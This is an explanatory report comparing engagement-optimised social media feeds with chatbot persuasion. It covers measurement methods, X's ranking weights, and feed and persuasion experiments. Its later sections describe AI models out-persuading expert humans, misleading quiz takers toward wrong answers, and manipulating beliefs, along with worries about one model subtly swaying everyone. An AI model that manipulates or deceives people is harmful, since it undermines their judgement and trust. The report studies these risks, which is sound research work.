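# Superhuman persuasion by AI compared with engagement-optimised recommender systems

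## What is being compared, and how influence is measured

Recommender systems select and order the posts, videos and products each person sees online, and on social media they produce the feed. Billions of people scroll through feeds, search results and streaming suggestions every day, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), and social media feeds have measurable political effects. Chatbots built on large language models instead write their own messages and answer the objections of the person typing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that the best chatbots now change minds more than expert human persuaders do in text conversations.

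Recommender systems gained influence over billions of people without having to argue for anything. To estimate how much influence an AI that argues better than any human would add, and how much of that would be harmful, we need to define "persuasion" and "superhuman" and find a way to measure the effects of a ten-minute conversation and a year of scrolling on the same scale.

### Feeds and the attention economy

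A large platform may hold billions of items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes four stages that usually turn them into a feed. The platform removes items that break its rules, quickly selects candidates that might interest the user, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order, for instance so that one source does not fill the screen. The platform's goals affect the feed mainly through the score. In the traditional design, machine-learning models estimate the probability that the user will click, like, share or comment, engineers assign each action a weight, and the system adds up the weighted probabilities. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.3 and ranks above a post that scores 0.2.

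Engagement is the general word for such actions. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why platforms pursue it. Companies care about advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps civic goals, but nobody has a good way to work out what showing one post at one moment contributes to any of these. Clicks and viewing time, however, give feedback on every post. Narayanan therefore defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, and treats it as a stand-in for the larger goals. YouTube ranks by expected watch time, while Facebook uses a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Engagement optimisation means tuning a system to increase such scores.

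Engagement optimisation makes its money in the attention economy, the business of winning people's time and selling it, mostly to advertisers. UBS's *Attention economy* traces the idea to a 1971 talk by Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who said that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". When people spend more time on an ad-funded platform, it earns more revenue and collects more data for targeting ads, which gives it a reason to seek still more of their time.

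An engagement score on its own contains no term for what users should believe. Advertisers and campaigners on the platform do want to influence beliefs, and an owner could build such a goal into the score's weights. But when users drift towards a view because posts expressing it held their attention, that is a by-product of optimising for engagement.

### What counts as persuasion

Whether a by-product counts as persuasion depends on the definition. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines persuasion as any process in which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, deliberately without requiring intent. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though nobody at Google had set out to convince him of this. The paper also lists recommender systems among the persuasive AI already in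 use. A definition that required intent would exclude much of what feeds do from the comparison.

A second dispute is whether manipulation counts as persuasion. Some philosophers reserve "persuasion" for appeals to reason and evidence, while others extend it to threats and force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist, which excludes coercion. This definition includes both rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a type of manipulation.

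Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It includes manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. The broad term is practical because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) explains, a person or model told to change someone's opinion will probably mix honest and manipulative methods, and there may be no clear line between them. A speaker who cites only true facts, but only the convenient ones, falls somewhere in the middle. An experiment that records how far opinions moved therefore measures persuasion in the broad sense, whatever its designers meant to study.

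El-Sayed and colleagues think generative AI carries a new kind of persuasion risk because a model can adjust its approach to each reply in real time, long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice, and humans review almost none of the exchanges. The last two reasons also apply to feeds, since years of scrolling can influence people in small steps and nobody reviews each person's feed. The first is the clearest difference, because a chatbot can write a message that fits what the person has just said, whereas a recommender system picks from messages that already exist.

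### What "superhuman" can mean

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on social media that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023). The post became a standard reference for concerns about AI persuasion, but the prediction is hard to check because it did not name a task or a setting. Selling a car, winning a debate and holding a coalition together are different skills, and few people excel at all of them.

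Linch (2026) proposes four rough tiers of persuasive ability in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. The lowest is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is peak human ability, with Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai as the examples for diplomacy and Bill Clinton for in-person political conversation. The fourth is superhuman ability, which a system has only if it is meaningfully better than such people in several important respects.

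Linch applies these tiers to a very broad definition of persuasion, including mass campaigns, capturing attention, building relationships and even inventing ideologies. By that definition, Linch's best guess in the autumn of 2026 was that AI fell somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Experimental results suggest a higher tier, but Linch gives them less weight than the apparent scarcity of large effects in the world. Someone who considers only short text conversations about policy could fairly call the same models superhuman. Because these judgements concern different tasks, "superhuman" means little unless the task and setting are specified.

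The term "superhuman" ranks a system against people without saying how large its effect is. If the best human advocate moves listeners by one point on a hundred-point scale, a machine that moves them by two is superhuman but still has very little effect. Measuring a system's influence therefore requires measuring the size of the shift.

### Measuring a shift

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions after a persuasive message and comparing them with the opinions of similar people who did not get it. Asking people whether the message seems persuasive is not an adequate substitute. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for rating the political persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on such impressions, because perceived and actual effectiveness rarely go together.

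Suppose a city is considering a new tram line. Researchers ask 2,000 residents how far they support it, from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. They then randomly assign the residents to two groups of 1,000. Those in one group chat with an AI that argues for the tram, and those in the control group chat with an AI about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 59 and the control group 51. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups, 8 percentage points. The first group's full 9-point rise would overstate the effect, because the control group also rose by 1 point, perhaps just from thinking about the question. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design for British policy issues, with a chat on a neutral topic as the control.

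An average rise of eight points on the scale could mean that everyone warmed to the tram a little, or that one person in ten moved from 10 to 90 while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Chen and colleagues used a five-point agreement scale, but for some results they recoded the answers as support or no support, so a percentage point there means one more supporter per hundred people. Readers comparing studies need to know which kind of point each one reports.

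Researchers can compare studies that use different scales by converting their effects to standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation of the tram answers is 25, the effect of 8 points is 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32 standard deviations. A weakness of this unit is that the same 8 points will look bigger on a question where people already agree closely, because the spread is small.

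In the tram experiment, every participant had the conversation because the researchers paid them to, but a real campaign can only invite people. Suppose it texts the chatbot's address to 1,000 residents and 200 of them open it. If those 200 move by 8 points and the other 800 do not move, the average among everyone invited rises by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. Statisticians call this effect of being invited the intention-to-treat effect. The effect on those who took part is still 8 points, which can be recovered by dividing 1.6 by 0.2, the share who took part.

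EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide for field researchers, sets out the conditions for that division, including that the invitation itself has no effect on people who ignore it. Even then, the 8 points apply only to the kind of person who accepts, who may be more curious or more open than other people. For the same reason, researchers cannot simply compare the 200 with everybody else. One remedy is a placebo. In one study, some households got an automated call urging them to vote and others got one urging them to recycle, so the researchers could compare the people who answered in each group.

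Mixing the two kinds of effect can distort a whole field's findings. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* describes how researchers have traditionally reported the effect of letters and text messages on everyone assigned to receive them, but the effect of phone calls and doorstep canvassing only on the people actually reached. This makes calls and canvassing look far more effective than they are in use. When every tactic is measured by assignment, they match text messages only at best-case contact rates, which may be unrealistically high. A comparison of chatbots with feeds could make the same mistake if it set the effect of a conversation that paid participants had to complete against the average effect of a feed on everyone with an account.

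### From one person to a population

Chen and colleagues build their framework on the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps: a voter must first receive a message and can only then accept it. They argue that research on AI has concentrated on the second step. Adding time as a third factor gives a simple formula:

**average shift in a population = share exposed × effect per exposed person × share that persists**

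In the tram case, if half of the effect remains after a month, the average shift among the 1,000 invited residents is 0.2 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. Doubling the number who open the chat would raise this average as much as doubling the AI's effect on each of them. A weakly persuasive system that reaches nearly everyone can therefore have more influence overall than a highly persuasive one that few people talk to.

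The formula is only a way to keep track of the factors, and it has several limitations. The factors are not independent, because the people who are easiest to reach may be easier or harder to persuade than others; Chen and colleagues suspect that their paid participants engaged more readily than typical Americans would. Persistence is meaningful only if a date is specified, and it matters less for a feed that people are exposed to every day than for a single conversation. For a feed, "effect per exposed person" has to cover everything a person saw over the whole period. The formula also omits what persuaded people tell their friends and the efforts of the other side. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI-written arguments for opposing causes will cancel each other out.

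Judging the damage also requires knowing who chooses the direction of the influence. A shift of 0.8 points is the same size whether it is towards vaccination or away from it. With a chatbot, the direction may come from whoever writes its instructions, or from its training without anyone having chosen it. Sam Altman has come to worry about the second case. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he imagined the whole world talking to one model that subtly convinces people of something, with no intention behind it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people are pretty hard to persuade. Both could be right, because Cowen was talking about the effect per person, and a small effect would be enough for what Altman fears if nearly everyone is exposed and pushed in the same direction.

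The method of influence also matters to the direction question. On many accounts, manipulation does some harm in itself, even when the result is good, because it bypasses a person's judgement. Honest argument can also lead to harm, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone persuaded, on good grounds, to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to.

Measuring influence also requires knowing what people do as a result. Burtell and Woodside recall an old warning from the psychology of persuasion that someone may seem convinced but show no lasting change in behaviour. Surveys can measure whether people seem convinced but often miss what they do afterwards, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would give real money to charity. Whether the average effect is the right measure depends on the kind of action. Votes add up,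 so a small average shift can change the result of a close election. With fraud or self-harm, an average can hide severe harm to a few people. A chatbot that talks one user in 1,000 out of their savings and doesn't affect the rest has an average effect close to zero.

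## What engagement-optimised feeds have been shown to do

Most platforms keep their ranking code secret. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and in August 2026 it added the weights that determine which posts rank higher, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still can't confirm that the live site runs exactly this code. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the published code a "redacted" version that nobody could really use for an audit. The code does still show how a working feed turns predictions about a person into a list of posts.

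### How a ranking system picks a post

When someone opens the app, X gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the documentation it released with its code (X, 2026). Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a search of everybody else's posts, in which a model turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked.

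Another model, adapted from xAI's chatbot Grok, estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or report each remaining post, mute its author, and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions. A post's score is the usual weighted sum of these probabilities.

In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. A popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes came from dividing 234 by 0.5. JOPR explains that this is wrong because each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Rare actions need large weights, or they would barely affect the total.

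The system then adjusts some scores. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from strangers keep 75%. Out of a few thousand candidates, the system keeps 50 and shows 35. Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history used for the next predictions. *Pay Attention*, an opinion paper by Michel and Gandon that calls for regulation of the attention market, describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, because each reaction shapes the choices that the user will react to later.

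Suppose two posts about a new tram line compete for one place. The first calmly explains the route. The second calls the line's opponents selfish liars. With invented probabilities and X's August weights for three actions, the scores are:

| Action | Weight | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% → 0.060 | 6% → 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 5% → 0.250 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
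| **Score** | | **0.108** | **0.233** |

The angry post scores much higher, although the user is twice as likely to like the calm one. It would still rank higher if it came from a stranger, which would cut its score by a quarter. The predicted chance that the user reports the angry post would have to be nearly four times higher for the calm post to rank first.

A small change to the rules can reverse this result. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, describes a new label for posts that push people to reply. Predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with this label. Without its reply points, the angry post would score −0.017 and rank below the calm one. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched the rule on.

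The example also depends on anger attracting replies. Michel and Gandon accept that negative emotion catches attention, but they warn that catching attention is different from producing engagement, and note that some studies have found that people share positive posts more.

### How a feed could change people without aiming to

If the user in the example comes to despise opponents of the tram, that is a side effect of a system built to get replies. A different kind of side effect would arise if the system could raise its score by changing the user. Imagine someone who clicks on 10% of varied posts and 8% of angry partisan ones. A system built to get the next click would show varied posts and get about 100 clicks from 1,000 posts. Suppose that after seeing 50 partisan posts, this person would click on 14% of any further ones. Showing only partisan posts would then get 4 clicks from the first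 50 and 133 from the other 950, or 137 in total. A system built to maximise clicks over a whole year would therefore do better by changing the person first. Narrower tastes are also easier to predict, so the system would fill fewer places on the screen with posts the person ignores.

X's published scorer looks short-sighted in this sense, since it rates each post by the user's likely response to that post. But companies also test versions of a ranking system on different groups of users and keep the ones that bring people back, as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out. A version that happened to change its users so that they returned more often would win the trial, and the engineers might never learn why. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments described below do not test for it.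 They compare people who had different feeds and measure what changed.

### What happened when X users switched the algorithm on

The strongest evidence that an ordinary commercial feed can move political opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 X let users choose between its default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they followed. Working independently of X, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and surveyed them. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

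Milli and colleagues tested an older ranking system than the one described above. They report that it predicted ten kinds of engagement. It also relied on hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

The study contained two experiments because participants started with different feed settings. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched to the algorithmic feed. The rest had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them switched to the chronological one. The figures below are the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept their old setting.

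| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

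All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right column are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined every question about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it on did not change party identification or affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one.

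These estimates are less precise than they would be with the full sample of nearly 5,000, because effects appeared only in the part of the study with 1,206 participants. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The figures are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the roughly 15% of participants who did not report sticking to their assigned feed most of the time. The estimates for those who complied were very similar.

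To find out why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had such different results, the team asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

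Switching the algorithm off therefore doesn't return people to where they started. Those who switched it off still followed the accounts they had added while it was on, and kept seeing their posts.

The contrast might instead reflect who seeks out a chronological feed. In this sample, those people were slightly older, more educated and keener on hard news. The contrast remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such traits, but they could not adjust for everything. For example, people who want control over their feed might react differently when an algorithm takes it over.

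It is also unclear whether anyone intended the shift to be conservative. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work finding that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift may be a by-product of a system that promoted whatever was engaging, at a time when the engaging political posts happened to be conservative. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. The experiment cannot establish whether the tilt was deliberate or accidental, because either kind could show users the same posts.

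### Why Meta's experiments found no change in attitudes

Before the X study, the best evidence suggested that changing the feed algorithm did not change political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, the switch increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and reduced uncivil content by 43%, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Yet polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not measurably change.

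Other experiments in the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics had similar results. Removing all reshared posts from Facebook feeds did not change political attitudes, and neither did cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (July 2026) report in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that reducing what people saw from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% had no measurable effect, even among those who had been seeing the most of this content.

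The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiments removed features from the feeds of people who had used algorithmic feeds for years. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they also found no effect on political attitudes. Neither the Meta experiments nor the X study found a change in affective polarisation. The opinions that did change on X were about events in the news, and these are probably less settled than a person's feelings about the two parties.

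The platforms also differed in how much political content they showed. It made up 13.5% of the average participant's feed on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram, but about half of the posts in either feed in the X study. If feeds change political views by showing people political content, there was far more opportunity for that on X.

Timing may also have hidden an effect. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021, told an interviewer that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed too. She added that Meta had already introduced some of its most aggressive election safeguards (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people on chronological feeds also still saw posts from friends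 whose own feeds were algorithmic.

Iyer also reports that Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who was the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. This is a reason to ask which experiments were never run, but it casts little doubt on the ones that were, because Meta could not censor the findings and the lead academic authors had the final say over what they wrote.

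None of this shows that Facebook's algorithm changed people's politics before 2020. The paper on the like-minded-sources experiment offered a simpler explanation, that persuasion is difficult and its effects are often small and temporary. To settle the question, researchers would have to turn the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it, and such users are hard to find.

Experiments in which people leave a platform avoid the problem of the leftover follow list. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, before the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Someone who leaves Facebook also loses friends' messages, news links and advertisements, so these studies measure the effect of the whole platform and can't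 isolate the effect of ranking.

### Anger and hostility in the feed

Critics of social media often worry more about how much users come to hate each other than about which policies they support. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to test whether its ranking algorithm makes this hostility worse. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and the team compared them with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

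The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the comparison feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the author's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices. The comparison feed came from the same followed accounts, so users' choices about whom to follow cannot explain the difference.

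To test whether users simply like angry tweets, Milli and colleagues asked them whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed, so on politics the algorithm was supplying what people responded to rather than what they said they wanted.

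Showing people the tweets they say they want might not solve the problem. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets each user rated highest, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common as before.

An audit shows what is in a feed and how people react to single posts, but not whether repeated exposure to hostile posts changes their feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* by rearranging the X feeds of 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing several hostile attitudes at once, such as contempt for the other party and support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved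 these posts far down some participants' feeds, inserted extra ones at random positions in others' feeds, and left the control groups' feeds unchanged.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but that change is slow, at less than a degree of cooling a year. The margin of error puts the 2.1-degree effect between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees. Nobody checked weeks later whether the change had lasted.

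The experiment also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, and that hiding the hostile ones had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This weakens the claim that feeds depend on hostility to stay profitable. Political posts overall attracted more engagement than other posts, so a ranker could increase the amount of hostility just by showing more political posts.

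This seems to conflict with Gauthier and colleagues, who found no effect on affective polarisation when they turned on X's entire algorithm. One possible reason is that Piccardi and colleagues changed only the most hostile posts, while switching feeds changes everything at once. For instance, X's algorithmic feed contained 21% more posts from entertainment accounts. The evidence suggests that a ranking system that shows users more or less hostility can shift their feelings slightly within a week, but nobody has shown that X's or Meta's own ranking has, overall, made users dislike the other party more.

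In August 2026, Bonk reported on a new study that found X's algorithm prioritises posts that provoke outrage, with a larger effect on Democrats' feeds (*Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

### Time, compulsive use and wellbeing

Engagement-optimised feeds increase the time people spend on a platform. In the Meta experiment, people who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. By those figures, switching to the chronological feed cut time on the platform by about a fifth. According to Iyer, people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so a platform that gave up engagement ranking while its competitors kept it might mainly send its users to them.

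Whether the extra time is harmful depends on whether people are glad they spent it. Milli and colleagues' ratings suggest a mixed answer, since users mildly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but disliked the political tweets it chose. Hours alone also can't show compulsion, because a usage log looks the same for someone who enjoys two hours of videos and someone who tried to stop after twenty minutes but watched for two hours.

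Arguments about compulsive use usually focus on features of the app other than its ranking. Michel and Gandon list several that they say exploit psychological weaknesses. Infinite scrolling removes the natural stopping point. With autoplay, viewers have to act to stop watching rather than to continue. Pulling down to refresh works like a slot machine, because the reward is unpredictable. Michel and Gandon also cite Google's 2018 statement that recommendations accounted for 70% of YouTube viewing time.

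Michel and Gandon draw on more than 70 papers and books to argue for regulation, but they did not measure how many people lose control of their use. The feed experiments don't show this either. They compared different ways of ordering posts within the same app, so any effect of infinite scrolling or notifications would have been the same in both groups and would not have shown up in the comparison.

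California's privacy rules, which Michel and Gandon quote, give intent less weight than this debate does. They define a "dark pattern" as an interface that has the effect of substantially impairing a user's autonomy or choice, so the company's intention does not settle whether a design qualifies. A design that an automated trial selected because it kept people scrolling could therefore count as a dark pattern, even if no engineer meant to trap users.

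Randomised experiments have found that feeds affect people's mood during use, but have not found significant lasting effects on wellbeing. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt while scrolling. Showing them fewer hostile posts reduced their reported anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more increased it by about the same amount. The differences in emotion were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction after seven weeks of either feed. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's tweets left readers both angrier and happier, which may be part of why people return.

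Correlational studies can cover longer periods and rarer harms, but they are much harder to interpret. If heavy users of a feed are unhappier than light users, the feed may have made them unhappy, unhappy people may scroll more, or loneliness may cause both the unhappiness and the scrolling. Michel and Gandon point to research on suicide attempts by teenagers who had been bullied online. An average over thousands of users would hide such grave cases, but it is unclear from them how much a ranking system contributed beyond what the bullies did.

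The largest gap in this evidence concerns children, because the Meta experiments, the Twitter audit and the re-ranking study included only adults. A finding that ranking leaves the average adult's wellbeing unchanged for a few weeks is weak evidence of how the same feed affects a thirteen-year-old who uses it for years.

### Which harms are well established

Experiments leave little doubt that engagement ranking makes people use platforms more and changes what they see there. The evidence that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured angry and hostile posts is nearly as strong, since it comes from a careful audit that controlled for whom people followed. Feeds can probably also shift opinions on current events, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from a single experiment, run over one summer on an unusually political platform. Lasting effects on polarisation and adult wellbeing are still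 disputed, and most randomised tests of real platforms' ranking have found no such effects. The feed experiments provide almost no evidence either way on compulsive use or harm to minors.

Even a small effect on opinions would matter on a platform as large as X. In comments gathered by Science Media Centre Spain, the philosopher Belén Laspra cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 21% of American adults, or roughly 54 million people, said they used X. The 4.7 and 5.5 points from the X experiment can't be applied to all of them, because those figures come from active users who had previously avoided the algorithm, and the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

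The experiments could also miss the largest effect, because each one changed the feeds of only a limited group. If engagement ranking has led politicians, journalists and ordinary users to write angrier posts, as Milli and colleagues suggest it might, both the treatment and control groups have been reading those posts, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect.

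## How far one conversation with an AI moves people

People in the feed experiments scrolled for weeks. A conversation with a chatbot may last only a few minutes, but it can focus entirely on one person and one question. In the most thorough experiments so far, text conversations with AI that typically took 14 minutes moved people's views on a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 points for professional canvassers. When the researchers asked again, usually ten months later, about 2 points of the AI's effect remained.

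### From parity to a lead

Until 2025, direct comparisons suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Positive values mean that the AI was more persuasive. The pooled value was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no detectable difference on average.

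That average covers very different experiments. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, which gave the model no chance to answer objections, and five used models from the GPT-3 generation. Two measured only how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. When they accounted for the model, the topic and the format together, AI did about half a standard deviation better relative to humans in back-and-forth conversations than in single messages. But this calculation fits six numbers to twelve results, and they warn it may be overfitted.

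Two experiments with live conversations gave early signs that AI is more persuasive than people. In one, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4 online, and gave some of the opponents personal information about the participant. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without it. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1). Without the information, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

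The paper originally reported that personalised GPT-4 also beat plain GPT-4. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error, and that difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment still shows that a personalised AI beat people, but not that the personal information was the reason.

The human debaters had no money at stake, which may have made the AI look better than it was. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid both quiz takers and human persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared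 with 59.9% for human persuaders. The next table shows how persuasion affected the quiz takers' scores.

| Share of answers that were correct | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's lead over humans began at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each quiz question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount it after seeing that it was unreliable. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant lead overall, although it was better than humans at misleading people.

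### AI against trained and well-paid experts

The human persuaders in those experiments were ordinary members of the public. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with much stronger human persuaders. Two of these tested how far four groups of people and leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI could change opinions on British policy.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in points |
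|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from an online research panel | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who got through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 world-championship debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts had time to prepare and incentives to do well, including cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and competed for prizes. Each debater held about five practice conversations with real participants, lasting about an hour and a half in total. One weakness is that nobody told them how persuasive they had been in those conversations. In a later experiment, the researchers gave debaters that feedback and other coaching, but AI was still more persuasive.

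Each participant first rated a position on one of ten policy issues by answering three questions on scales from 0 to 100. Software then matched the participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The two exchanged messages for up to ten turns, and the participant could leave after the second. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. Afterwards, they answered the three questions again.

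The canvassers moved participants 6.9 points further than the control chat did, and AI moved participants 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Among participants who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. An average shift of about 13 points can produce shares this high because someone who starts just below the middle of the scale can change sides by moving only a little. Some people would have crossed the middle after a neutral chat, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48% alone.

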